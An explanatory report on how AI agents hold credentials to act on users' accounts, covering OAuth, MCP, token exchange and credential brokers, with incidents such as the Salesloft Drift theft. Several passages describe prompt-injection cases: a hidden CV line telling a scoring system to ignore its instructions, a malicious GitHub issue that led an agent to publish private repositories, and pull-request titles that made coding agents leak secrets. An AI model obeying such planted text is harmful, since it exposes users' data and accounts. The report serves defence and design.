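# Credentials and authorization for AI agents that act on users' accounts

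## What does it take for an AI agent to act on someone's account?

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it call tools and act on outside services. People now connect agents to their email, bank and cloud accounts, and each service must decide which of an agent's requests to carry out. It does this mostly by checking credentials. A credential is anything a program presents to gain access, such as a password, a token or a cryptographic key. Engineers designed most of today's credentials for ordinary programs, whose code fixes in advance what they will ask for. An agent, however, chooses its actions as it runs, partly based on text that strangers wrote. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that a user typically states only a goal, so the agent's plan is still incomplete when the user hands over authority.

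Ana, a hypothetical user, has an assistant that sorts her mail, pays a supplier's invoice for 240 euros and shuts down an idle cloud server.

### Who holds the credential

Each of these jobs involves five parties. Ana is the user, who owns the accounts. The model takes in text and produces text. The agent runtime is the ordinary program that runs the model, carries out its tool calls and owns its network connections. The service is the mail provider, the bank or the cloud company. The operator is the company that runs the agent. It chooses the model and the tools, sets the policies and often sets up the credentials. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the difficulty to the fact that the party that chooses an action, the person who asked for the task, the program that holds the credential and the service that receives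 the request may all be different.

In a typical set-up, the runtime holds the credential. The runtime gives the model a list of tools with descriptions, and the model outputs a structured call, such as a call to a payment tool with a payee and an amount. The runtime then sends the request to the bank with the credential attached and adds the bank's answer to the text the model works from. The model can therefore spend Ana's money without seeing her bank token. Hiding the token from the model is worth doing, but it gives only limited protection because the model's output still determines what the runtime does with the token.

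Many runtimes make these connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. A program called an MCP server offers the tools, and a client inside the agent runtime sends it requests. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported in July that the protocol's main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the application that hosts the model responsible for handling the user's authorization decisions and keeping each server from reading the whole conversation.

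An MCP server often requires a second credential, because it has to log in to the service behind it. South (2025) noted in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, that the protocol had not yet fully standardized this login and that developers often built their own solutions.

### Authentication and authorization

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines whether that party may do what it requests. South explains that an agent working for a user needs two authentications. The service has to verify that the software is the client it claims to be, and it has to establish who the user is and which permissions she meant to delegate.

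An action can pass both checks and still lack authority. Permission for one step also does not carry over to the next. In Zhou and Zhang's example, authority to access a document need not include authority to transmit it. Similarly, Ana's permission to read an invoice is not permission to pay it. Zhou and Zhang distinguish a grant, in which a user delegates part of her authority under stated conditions, from an approval, in which she explicitly confirms one sensitive operation. Standard web authorization systems are designed to produce grants.

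### One OAuth grant, step by step

An AI agent can be authorized to act on someone's account through OAuth 2.0, which was created to stop people from giving their passwords to other companies' applications. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with password sharing. The application had to store the password, typically in clear text, and gained far more access than it needed. The user could not cut off one application without changing the password for all of them. A break-in at any one application exposed everything the password protected.

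OAuth gives each application its own token instead. Hardt defines four roles. Ana is the resource owner, the assistant's runtime is the client, the mail service is the resource server, and the mail provider's sign-in system is the authorization server. The model has no role of its own, as OAuth treats the whole assistant as one client program.

1. The runtime opens Ana's browser at the authorization server. The link carries the assistant's client identifier, the permissions it wants and the address to which the browser should return.
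2. The authorization server signs Ana in and shows her a consent screen. On the screen that Google's *How user authorization works* describes, she approves each requested permission individually. She types her password only here, so the runtime never receives it.
3. The authorization server sends the browser back to the runtime with an authorization code, a short-lived string that works once. Hardt recommends a lifetime of ten minutes at most.
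4. The runtime sends the code directly to the authorization server and asks for a token. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the runtime also reveals a random secret whose fingerprint it sent in the opening request, so a thief who intercepts the code alone cannot redeem it.
5. The authorization server returns an access token and, if its policy allows, a refresh token. In the sample reply that Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, print for the companion standard on token use, the access token expires after 3,600 seconds.
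6. The runtime calls the mail service with the access token in the header of the request. The service checks the token and returns Ana's messages.
7. When the access token expires, the service refuses the next call. The runtime sends the refresh token to the authorization server and receives a new access token. Nobody asks Ana again.

The last step lets the assistant work overnight. It also makes the refresh token a more valuable secret than the access token. The refresh token never goes to the mail service, but it can last longer than hundreds of access tokens. Google lists several reasons a refresh token can stop working. For most applications still in testing, it expires after seven days. Each application is also limited to 100 refresh tokens per account, beyond which a new token silently invalidates the oldest. Some organizations also force their users to sign in to Google's cloud again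 every one to 24 hours. An agent running on such a user's credentials stops when that period ends, and Google tells developers not to put user credentials on servers for long-running jobs.

The permissions on the consent screen are called scopes. A token's scopes determine which kinds of operation it permits, so a Google token for Calendar does not open Contacts. Each service defines its own scopes. If the runtime requests an operation the token doesn't cover, the service can refuse with an "insufficient scope" error, and the runtime may then ask Ana for more permissions. Scopes are usually coarse. The MCP authorization text uses "files:read" and "files:write" as its examples. A payment scope that coarse would let the assistant make payments without restricting the recipient or the amount. Unless the bank applied its own limits, the same token would work for paying 240 euros to the supplier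 or 24,000 euros to a stranger.

The access token in step 6 is normally a bearer token, which Jones and Hardt define as one that any party in possession can use in every way that any other party in possession can. The service can't tell from the token who is holding it. MCP slightly limits the damage a copied token can do. The runtime must name the server for which it wants a token, and each server must reject tokens meant for another. A copied token therefore works at only one server, but it works there from any computer until it expires or someone revokes it.

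### What a digital signature proves

A digital signature lets a program prove that it holds a secret key without sending the key. The signer has two matched keys: a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. Software combines the private key with a message to compute the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that message. If someone changes 240 euros to 2,400 in the message after it is signed, the check fails.

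A valid signature shows that a party able to use the private key signed exactly this text. It does not show that the key's owner read the text or wanted what it describes. It also does not show, on its own, that the message is new, so a thief can resend an old signed order unless the text includes a one-time number or a date that the recipient checks.

Google's service accounts, which belong to an application rather than a person, use signatures in this way. The application signs a short request with its private key, and the authorization server returns an access token. The private key is never sent over the network in this exchange, but the access token is, and it works as in step 6.

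A signature's value as evidence depends on the text it covers and whose key made it. If the runtime's key signs a payment request, the bank learns that the request came from something with access to that key. If Ana's key signs the words "pay 240 euros to this supplier", the bank has evidence that Ana approved the payment. Some designs lock the private key inside a device's hardware (a device-bound key), and others have the user sign limits for an agent that will act later (a mandate).

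### Three failures

Three failures recur in every arrangement of this sort, and they call for different defences.

**The credential is copied and used elsewhere.** An attacker finds a token in a leaked file or a server log and uses it from another computer. This danger is old, and Jones and Hardt advised against putting tokens in web addresses because servers are likely to log the addresses.

**Hostile software runs on the same machine.** Ana might install a useful-looking tool that also contains an attacker's code. Under the Model Context Protocol, MCP servers that run locally and exchange text directly with the runtime take their credentials from the environment, which is the group of settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Other programs running under Ana's user account can often read those settings. Hostile software can copy the credentials it finds, but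 it can also send requests from Ana's own machine or get the runtime to send them. A defence that only makes credentials useless elsewhere doesn't stop those requests.

**The agent is misled by text it reads.** Prompt injection is text that steers an agent reading it into doing something its user did not ask for. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the system to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may do so. The model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as a single run of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing in that process separates commands from documents. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, which programmers fixed with queries that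 keep the user's input apart from the command, so that the database engine can never execute the input. David C sees no such fix for language models and thinks there may never be one. Training models to give instructions priority and marking off untrusted text both lower the odds of a successful attack.

Prompt injection needs no stolen credential. The token is genuine, the right runtime holds it, and the request may well fall within its scopes.

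This kind of failure is much older than language models. Norm Hardy named it in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also tell the compiler which file to write debugging output to. The company's billing file was in the compiler's directory. When one user gave that file's name, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

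Nobody had broken in. Hardy argues that the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from the company to write the statistics and authority from the user to write the debugging output, but no way to state which it was using. Hardy favoured a remedy based on capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give.

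An agent is a deputy of this kind. It acts with Ana's authority and reads text from everyone who writes to her. Surapani and colleagues observe that an inbox the agent has permission to read can also carry hostile instructions. Hardy's compiler could be fixed because the file name came in through a known slot, so a programmer could tie the user's own permissions to it. A model has no such slot, which is why David C calls it "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting what a confused agent can do.

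David C passes on a rule, from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model reading some party's text should drop to that party's privileges. Under this rule, Ana's assistant should have no access to her bank while it reads mail from strangers. That is sensible for sorting mail but awkward for paying the invoice, which arrives by email and which the assistant has to read.

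### What Ana's services know when the request arrives

Suppose all three services accept bearer tokens. Each can check which client received the token and whether the token is valid, is unexpired, belongs to Ana's account, and has scopes that cover the operation. None can determine whether the request came from the assistant's runtime or from someone with a copy of the token. They also can't determine whether Ana asked for the action or a sentence in an email prompted it, or whether she is at her desk or asleep.

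An assistant that uses a web browser where Ana is signed in may leave even less trace. South warns that agents' actions are often indistinguishable from their users', and that agents operating a browser bypass the controls services have built into their programming interfaces.

The rest depends on the account. The mail provider stores the messages, so it knows who sent the message the assistant is filing and can scan it for hostile text. It can't see how the model interpreted that text, or that the same runtime also holds a bank token.

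The bank sees an amount and a destination account, and can compare both with earlier payments to the supplier, but it does not see the invoice. If a forged email gives Ana's assistant a new account number for the supplier, the resulting order has the right amount and the right scope, and the money goes to the forger.

The cloud company receives an instruction to stop a particular server, and its own measurements may confirm that the server has been idle for weeks. But Ana may be keeping it as a spare in case the main one fails, and she may never have written that down.

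## What goes wrong when agents hold long-lived shared tokens?

The access token in the OAuth example expires after an hour, but many agents hold credentials that last for months or years. One kind is an API key, a string that a service issues to a program and accepts in place of a login. Another is a personal access token, which works the same way but carries a particular user's permissions. GitHub, where many programmers store their code, offers these tokens for use in scripts. A refresh token that an agent's operator keeps on file is also a long-lived credential.

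All of these are bearer credentials, so they work from any machine. A stolen refresh token can be slightly harder to use, because the authorization server may also require the application's secret, but an operator that stores the two together will probably lose both at once.

These tokens also allow every action in their scope. A cloud key that lets Ana's assistant stop one idle server may also let anyone who holds it delete every server she has.

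Finally, long-lived shared tokens work until someone revokes them, which can take years. In January 2026, GitGuardian (2026), a company that sells tools for finding leaked keys, tokens and passwords, retested a set that it had confirmed as working in 2022. More than 64% still worked. Some owners may mistake deleting a key for revoking it. Git, the program that most developers use to record versions of their code, keeps every earlier version, so a deleted key remains in the older copies. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, an article that GitGuardian sponsored, adds that such a key still opens the account until its owner revokes it.

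### What sharing costs

Sharing makes these problems worse, whether a user lends her own token to an agent, several agents use one token, or one vendor stores tokens for many customers.

Suppose Ana pastes her personal access token into the assistant's settings. The service logs the assistant's requests under her name, so if a file disappears, no one can tell from the log whether she or the assistant deleted it. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists this missing attribution among four recurring failures in how agents log in, and adds that nothing ties an action to the person who authorized it. If Ana cancels the token to stop the assistant, she also breaks her backup script and anything else that uses it. A separate token for the assistant fixes most of this with little effort.

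When several agents share a key, the log shows which key was used but not which agent used it. An MCP server that holds one key for all its callers has this problem by design, and Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* warns that without rules tying permissions to each caller's role, callers may get more access than they need. Cancelling the key stops every agent at once. To replace it without causing an outage, the company must first work out which programs depend on it, so a busy team may put the job off.

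A vendor that serves many companies usually holds a separate token for each. To connect Microsoft's Security Copilot to other firms' security products, for instance, customers must first give Microsoft passwords, API keys or application secrets, which it stores on its servers, according to Okta's *Threat Research*. Each customer's log correctly attributes the activity to the vendor's application. A customer can revoke its own token if it hears of a theft, but it cannot see into the vendor's credential store, and a single break-in there can expose every customer.

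### Salesloft Drift: one store, hundreds of companies

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies connect to their sales software. Its owner, Salesloft, held the OAuth tokens for those connections. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports the company's account of how intruders stole them, based on an investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Between March and June 2025 the intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where they downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens.

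Many of those tokens gave access to accounts at Salesforce, where companies keep records of their clients. Google's report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The intruders counted the records in each account and then exported large volumes of them, including user lists and support cases. They then searched the exported data for more credentials, such as Amazon cloud keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Google's researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organizations, and CyberScoop reported that the group stole data from hundreds.

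The thieves sent their requests from rented servers and through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and the tokens worked there as well as they had for Drift. Rapid7's *Safeguarding Salesforce* (2025) points out that the thieves also needed no password and faced no second login check. Because the tokens were Drift's own, nobody could use them to tell theft from normal use. Larsen and colleagues told customers to search their logs for particular network addresses and the labels the thieves' software attached to its requests.

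On 9 August the intruders used tokens from Drift's email connection to read a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. The tokens' scope covered only accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, so the intruders could not reach other accounts in the same organization.

On 20 August, twelve days after the first known theft, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift token. This disconnected the thieves and every legitimate customer. It had no effect on the Amazon keys and passwords in the exported records, which each company had to find and replace itself.

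In a similar case in October 2026, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 went from a compromise of the software supplier ConnectWise to abusing application credentials in Microsoft 365 accounts, according to Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026). ARTEX is an open-source program, built for authorized security testing, in which AI agents plan and carry out attacks to reach a goal the operator sets. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that the group tried to sign in to accounts at more than 2,250 organizations. This figure doesn't show how many attempts succeeded.

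### GitHub MCP: one token for every repository

In the 2025 GitHub case, as Ganesan summarizes it, an attacker exposed private data without needing to steal a token. The attacker posted a malicious issue, a public note normally used to report bugs, on a public code repository. An agent connected to GitHub through an MCP server read the issue and followed its instructions. It opened the user's private repositories and published their contents in a public pull request, a proposed change that anyone can read.

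Ganesan attributes the damage to a single token that covered every repository the user could reach. If the token had covered only the public repository, the hostile issue might still have misled the agent, but the agent would have had nothing private to publish. Because the token carried the user's own permissions, GitHub had no reason to refuse any of the requests. The account covers one agent and one user's repositories, so it shows that the method works but not how often attackers have used it.

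A related attack in 2026, which Ganesan lists as "Comment and Control", targeted the credentials themselves. A crafted pull-request title got several coding agents running on automated build systems to leak the secrets stored there back through the code-hosting site.

### Nx, Shai-Hulud and tokens on developers' machines

In 2025 attackers published poisoned versions of Nx, a popular package on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code. Installing one ran a script that searched the computer for sensitive files. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* reports that the script also checked for command-line AI agents (Claude, Gemini and Amazon's Q) and used any it found to help look for secrets. Ganesan counts 2,349 credentials stolen from 1,079 machines. The script could take the tokens because they were stored on disk, as is common, where any program running under the developer's account could read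 them.

Shai-Hulud was a worm, a program that spreads by itself, and it used long-lived tokens to move from one victim to the next. Once it ran on a developer's machine, it stole npm and GitHub tokens. If a token could publish packages, the worm used it to release infected versions of those packages, which then infected the people who installed them. Ganesan attributes the spread to long-lived publishing tokens that worked from any machine.

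A second wave began in November 2025. GitGuardian analysed the data stolen from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets in 294,842 places. Each secret appeared about nine times on average, so replacing one would have meant tracking down several copies. Most of the machines (59%) were automated systems that companies use to build and test software, not personal computers.

Slow revocation gave an offshoot of the worm another opening. In mid-May 2026 someone used secrets stolen from Microsoft's build systems to publish malicious Python packages. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* reports, citing the security firm Cloudsmith and the analysis site OpenSourceMalware, that Microsoft appears never to have replaced the secrets. The same attacker then seems to have reused them to compromise 73 Microsoft repositories, 49 of them in the group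 that holds its Azure cloud code.

Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) describes a November 2026 attack on Microsoft's Agent Framework, a package for building agents. Attackers put malicious code in two releases of the package, which has 192,534 downloads a month. The code ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used the framework. It read the settings of up to 300 other running programs, copied the credential files of common developer tools, and requested new tokens for the infected machine from cloud services.

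StepSecurity, one of three firms that detected the releases, found no confirmation that any service had done so. If one had, replacing every stored key would not have shut the attacker out, because tokens already issued stay valid and the attacker could use a machine that can request tokens to get more. An attacker can therefore take more than static keys from a compromised computer.

### From a GitHub search to stolen cloud secrets in five minutes

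Attackers have long searched public code for leaked keys, and they now use AI agents to do it. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* described attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets, the passwords applications use to log in. Anyone who has one can act as that application inside the organization that uses it. Help Net Security's report on ARTEX adds that the agents took storage keys, keys for AI services, and secrets from Key Vault, the Azure service where companies store other credentials.

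In the fastest intrusion, described most fully in the GitGuardian-sponsored article, an agent searched public GitHub, found a leaked application secret and used it to sign in to Microsoft's identity service as that application. It began pulling data from a Key Vault five minutes after starting its search. One batch of requests failed because the agent had used the wrong version of the interface, but it succeeded with the right one about 28 seconds later without human help. The application had permission to access the vault, so one leaked secret gave the agent access to the others stored there.

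The article treats this intrusion as part of the ARTEX campaign, whereas Cybersecurity360's *Artex* notes that Microsoft attributes it to agentic software in general. The difference matters little to the owner of the secret. The five-minute figure comes from a single case, and an FBI alert that the article cites reports that some intrusions took up to three hours to get from first targeting to privileged access. Even three hours leaves little time for a person to notice a leak, find out what depends on the key and cancel it.

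In its own test, GitGuardian planted nine credentials in a simulated repository and ran a version of ARTEX on it that had no dedicated tool for finding secrets. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine, including an Amazon key that was removed in the next saved version. It started looking within 13 seconds even when its instructions did not mention credentials. The model declined to use what it found, so the test measured only discovery.

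### How common the practice is

The most-quoted figures on agents' credentials come from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a study by the security company Astrix. Astrix collected 5,205 GitHub repositories that appeared to contain MCP servers and had a language model read each one's README, the file that explains how to install and use the code. By this count, 88% of the servers needed credentials, 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. Of the servers that used API keys, 79% took them from environment variables, settings that other programs on the same machine can often read.

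These numbers are rough. The model could not classify the credentials of another 26.4% of servers, but even if all of them used OAuth, its share would be only about 35%, so the ranking would not change. About 30% of the repositories the team downloaded did not contain a real server, so the percentages may be based on fewer than 5,205 servers. READMEs also describe what developers recommend, which may differ from what users do. Astrix sells products that address the problem it measured, and the study dates from October 2025, so practice may have changed since.

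OAuth tokens are not always safer than static keys. The tokens stolen in the Drift theft were OAuth tokens. In a piece contributed to The Hacker News, the security vendor Material Security argues that OAuth grants often outlive password changes and employees' departures. The company says its own research found that 45% of organizations do nothing to monitor such grants at scale.

GitGuardian, which scans public GitHub with automatic detectors, found 28.65 million new secrets exposed in code that people uploaded in 2025, 34% more than the year before. MCP configuration files contained 24,008 different secrets, of which 2,117 still worked. Those 24,008 are less than 0.1% of the year's total, so agents' configuration files are so far a small part of an old problem. The count of working secrets is probably too low, because automatic checks can't test every kind of credential and the count leaves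 out private repositories, which GitGuardian finds about six times as likely to contain secrets.

### Why people keep using them

A user can set up a static key in a minute by creating it on the service's website and pasting it into a file. With OAuth, the developer has to register the application and build the consent flow. Skverer notes that the developer may also have to keep users' tokens separate when one server works for several people. According to GitGuardian, popular guides to setting up MCP servers often recommend putting the key directly in a configuration file, so many people who do this are following instructions.

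Many MCP tools ask for an API key because not every service people want to connect supports OAuth, according to *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), by the security consultancy Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits found that even the official servers for Google Maps, GitLab and the Postgres database take their credentials through command-line settings or environment variables.

Some of these keys also protect very little. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) reports that about a third of the valid secrets in MCP files were keys for Firecrawl, Perplexity and Brave Search, which are web-search and page-collecting services. A thief could run up a bill with one of these keys but could not use it to read anyone's email. The database logins, 14% of the total, are more serious because they can expose stored data.

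Static keys also work overnight, when the user is away. Passkeys, which replace passwords with a signing key held on the user's device, require a person to touch or unlock the device each time, as Ganesan notes, so an agent cannot use them alone. A static key keeps working even when an organization forces its users to sign in again. Cloud providers can give programs running in their clouds short-lived credentials with no stored key, but Ganesan finds that this approach fits developers' laptops poorly. For an assistant that sorts mail on Ana's laptop while she sleeps, a key in a file may be the only option that both the service and the software support.

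## How much do shorter, narrower tokens and credential brokers help?

A service can keep using bearer tokens and make them less dangerous by issuing ones that expire within minutes, work at only one service and permit fewer actions. The operator can also move the credentials into a credential broker, a separate program that the agent has to send requests to. A stolen token still works for whoever holds it, but the holder has less time to use it and can do less with it.

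### Lifetimes and the arithmetic of theft

A thief who makes *r* calls a second with a token that has *T* seconds left can make *r* × *T* calls. At one call a second, the lifetime in seconds is also the number of calls:

| Token lifetime | Calls at one a second |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 2,592,000 |
| 24 hours | 86,400 |
| 1 hour | 3,600 |
| 15 minutes | 900 |
| 1 minute | 60 |

Shortening a token's lifetime from 30 days to 15 minutes cuts the number by a factor of 2,880. These are upper limits, because they assume the thief copies the token the moment the authorization server issues it. Many thefts happen much later. If somebody finds a token in a server log the next morning, a 15-minute token has already expired, while a 30-day token has about 29 days left.

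However, software can make far more than one call a second. At 100 a second, it can make 90,000 calls in 15 minutes. An attacker as fast as the agent that went from a GitHub search to stored secrets in five minutes could do a lot before a 15-minute token expires.

A short token lifetime limits the loss when the harm grows with the number of calls, as it does when someone copies a mailbox or exports a customer database. For payments and deletions, the loss depends mostly on what the token allows one call to do. A single request can send 24,000 euros from Ana's account or delete her server along with its data, and even a one-minute token leaves time for sixty such requests.

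Short lifetimes also make an agent more dependent on the sign-in system. An agent that works around the clock has to renew a 15-minute token 96 times a day and a one-minute token 1,440 times. If the sign-in system is down for longer than the token lasts, the agent stops.

Each renewal uses the refresh token, so a thief who also takes that token can keep getting new access tokens. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens, without giving a figure, and requires authorization servers to rotate refresh tokens for public clients, which are programs such as desktop applications that cannot keep a secret. With rotation, each renewal returns a new refresh token and cancels the old one. If a thief renews first, the real runtime later presents a cancelled token. This shows that two parties hold copies, and the authorization server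 can then cancel the whole grant. The thief keeps access until the real runtime tries to renew, which may not be until morning if Ana's laptop is closed for the night.

### Tokens that work at one service only

An agent runtime may connect to a dozen MCP servers, some of them written by strangers. If one token worked at all of them, any server that received it could use it at the others. To prevent this, the authorization server writes the intended recipient into the token's audience field, and each MCP server rejects tokens meant for another.

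The Model Context Protocol requires the runtime to name the target server even if the authorization server does not support this feature. Without that support, the token may have no audience restriction.

The rules also cover MCP servers that call other services. A server that reads Ana's mail for the assistant needs its own token from the mail provider and must not forward the one the runtime sent. Forwarding would work only if the mail provider accepted tokens meant for other services, and then a malicious MCP server could forward tokens too.

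### Permissions that include an amount and a payee

*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, adds the limits on amount and recipient that scopes lack. It defines a field called `authorization_details`, which an application can send with its request for permission. In the main example, a bank transfer, the field contains the type of permission (starting a payment), the address of the payments service, the amount (123.50 euros), the merchant's name and account number, and a payment reference. The authorization server uses these details to ask the user for consent, and enforces the result together with the payments service.

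With such a permission, Ana's assistant could hold a token for 240 euros to one supplier account. A thief who copied it could not send 24,000 euros elsewhere. Whether the thief could repeat the 240-euro payment depends on the bank, because each service defines what its fields mean. An authorization server must refuse a request containing a field it does not recognize, so a misspelled limit causes an error instead of being ignored.

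Requests need careful wording because every action listed in an entry applies to every kind of data listed there. An entry that lists "read" and "write" along with "contacts" and "photos" covers both actions on both kinds of data. An application that needs only to read contacts and change photos has to send two entries. There is also no general method for deciding whether one set of permissions is narrower than another, because "write" may include "read" at one service but not at another. Lodderstedt and colleagues therefore leave that comparison to each service, which means a bank or mail provider that adopts the standard has to write its own rules.

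A structured permission also doesn't protect the user if its details are wrong. If the account number came from a forged invoice, the token permits a payment to the forger.

### Trading a broad token for a narrow one

Ana may have granted her assistant broad access once, while a particular job needs much less. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, describe how a program can trade one token for another:

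1. The runtime sends the authorization server a token that represents Ana, called the subject token, and one that represents the assistant, called the actor token. It also identifies the service it wants to call and the scope it needs.
2. The authorization server validates both tokens and applies its own policy. Ana's token may include an entry that identifies who is allowed to act for her.
3. The authorization server returns a new token for that service and scope.

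The new token is often a JSON Web Token, a short structured text with the authorization server's signature. Decoded, one for Ana's mail could look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "mail-sign-in",
  "aud": "mail-api",
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": { "sub": "mail-assistant" },
  "scope": "mail.read",
  "iat": 1796115600,
  "exp": 1796116500
}
```

The `iss` field identifies the authorization server that issued the token, and `aud` identifies the one service that should accept it. The `sub` (subject) field identifies the person whose authority the token carries, and `act` (actor) identifies the party using that authority. The last two numbers are the issue and expiry times in seconds, which are 900 seconds apart.

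If the runtime sends only Ana's token, the new token has Ana in `sub` and no `act` field. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, because the service cannot tell the assistant from Ana. They call the version with both fields delegation. The mail provider needs delegation to log that the assistant deleted a message on Ana's behalf, to let Ana empty a folder but refuse the same request from the assistant, or to block the assistant without locking Ana out.

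If the assistant passes the job to an invoice-reading service, and that service makes its own token exchange, the new token lists the invoice service as the current actor, with the assistant nested inside it as an earlier actor. Jones and colleagues tell services to base access decisions only on the current actor, so a service can record the whole chain but must not refuse a request because of an earlier actor.

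The `act` field is reliable only if the authorization server authenticates the program requesting an exchange. Jones and colleagues warn that without this check, anyone with a stolen token can trade it for others. Even with the check, the field does not show whether a hostile email has misled the assistant, because the assistant is still the actor. Services also do not yet use the field uniformly. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing standards do not define a consistent way to represent delegated actors across the main kinds of token, or to mark each actor's type.

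Token exchange also leaves the original token valid. In one example from Jones and colleagues, a web service exchanges the token it received for one that lasts 60 seconds and works at a single back-end system. A thief who steals the original token can still do everything it allows. If Ana's runtime keeps the broad token in a file next to the narrow one, the exchange does little to protect her against hostile software on her laptop.

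### What the MCP specification of July 2026 requires

The Model Context Protocol specification of 28 July 2026 makes authorization optional. Servers that communicate over the web and support authorization should follow the specification's OAuth rules, but local servers, which take their credentials from the environment, should not. The rules therefore do not cover many of the locally stored keys described earlier.

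For servers that do follow the rules, the main requirements and recommendations are:

- The server must publish which authorization servers it works with, and the runtime must use that information to find them.
- The runtime must stop if the authorization server does not advertise support for the one-time secret that protects the authorization code.
- The server should tell the runtime which scopes an operation needs, and the runtime should request only those.

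The way scopes accumulate weakens the last of these. When a token lacks a scope, the runtime should request a new token with that scope and all those it requested before, so that it keeps its earlier permissions. If Ana's assistant reads files on Monday and needs to write one on Tuesday, it will hold a token for both from then on. The specification has no step for dropping a scope that the assistant no longer needs.

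The July release also added a defense against mix-up attacks, which especially affect agents because they connect to many servers. In these attacks, a hostile authorization server gets the runtime to send it a code or token that an honest one issued. The runtime must now record which authorization server it is using before it opens Ana's browser. If the reply identifies its sender, the runtime must check that the identifier exactly matches the recorded one before redeeming the code. Authorization servers should include the identifier but do not yet have to, and if one neither sends it nor advertises support for it, the runtime proceeds without the check. The maintainers expect a later version to require the identifier.

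According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, a runtime may no longer reuse its own login credentials at a different authorization server. The release also began phasing out Dynamic Client Registration, which lets a program register itself automatically with an authorization server. The replacement identifies a program by a web address where its publisher hosts a description of it, so an authorization server can decide which publishers to trust. A program on a user's computer can still impersonate another program there, and the security rules recommend an extra warning on the consent screen in such cases.

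### Credential brokers

A credential broker is a separate component that keeps the credentials, and either makes authenticated calls for the agent or hands it short-lived tokens. Suppose Ana's assistant wants to stop her idle cloud server:

1. Ana goes through the cloud company's consent screen once, and the broker stores the refresh token. The runtime never receives it.
2. The model outputs a call to stop server 17, and the runtime forwards it to the broker with proof of which agent is asking.
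3. The broker checks its rules. They might let this assistant stop servers but not delete them.
4. The broker gets a short-lived access token, attaches it to the request and sends it to the cloud company.
5. The broker records the request and returns the cloud company's answer without the token.

A well-built runtime keeps tokens out of the model's text, but many agents can also run commands and read files on the machine where they work, and may find tokens there. If a broker had held the credentials on another machine, or under a different user account, the coding agents in the "Comment and Control" attack would have found no stored secrets to leak. Hostile software on the agent's machine would also find less to steal, and an operator could replace a credential in one place without changing every agent.

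A misled agent can still make harmful requests through the broker. In the 2025 GitHub case, a broker holding the same all-repositories token would have fetched the private code unless one of its rules forbade it. Hostile software can also send requests through the broker for as long as it controls the runtime.

Protection then depends on the broker's rules. The July MCP release puts the name of the requested tool in a header, so a gateway between the runtime and the server can block "delete server" without reading the rest of the message. But the amount and the payee are in the body. To catch a 24,000-euro payment that should have been 240 euros, a broker has to parse the bank's request format and check the amount against what Ana intended to pay. A broker also has to fix the destination of each credential. If the agent could choose the address, a hostile email might get it to request a call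 to the attacker's server, and the broker would attach Ana's token.

A broker that hands out short-lived tokens is easier to build because it doesn't have to interpret each service's requests, but the runtime then holds a token that something else on the machine can copy. With either design, the broker collects many credentials in one place, as the Salesloft Drift store did.

### Enterprise-managed authorization, a broker in use

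Many companies have an identity provider, a central system where employees sign in once to use all their work applications. An MCP extension called enterprise-managed authorization, which became stable in June 2026, turns that system into a broker. Employees usually have to approve each MCP server individually, but with the extension, an administrator approves a server once and the identity provider controls which employees' agents can connect.

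*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, describes the underlying exchange. Ana signs in to the agent application through her employer's identity provider. The application then asks the identity provider for a signed grant addressed to the authorization server of one service, such as the company's project tracker. The identity provider checks its policy, including Ana's groups and roles, and issues or refuses the grant. The application presents the grant to the tracker's authorization server and also logs in with its own credentials. That server checks the signature, the addressee and the application's identity, then issues an access token without showing Ana a consent screen.

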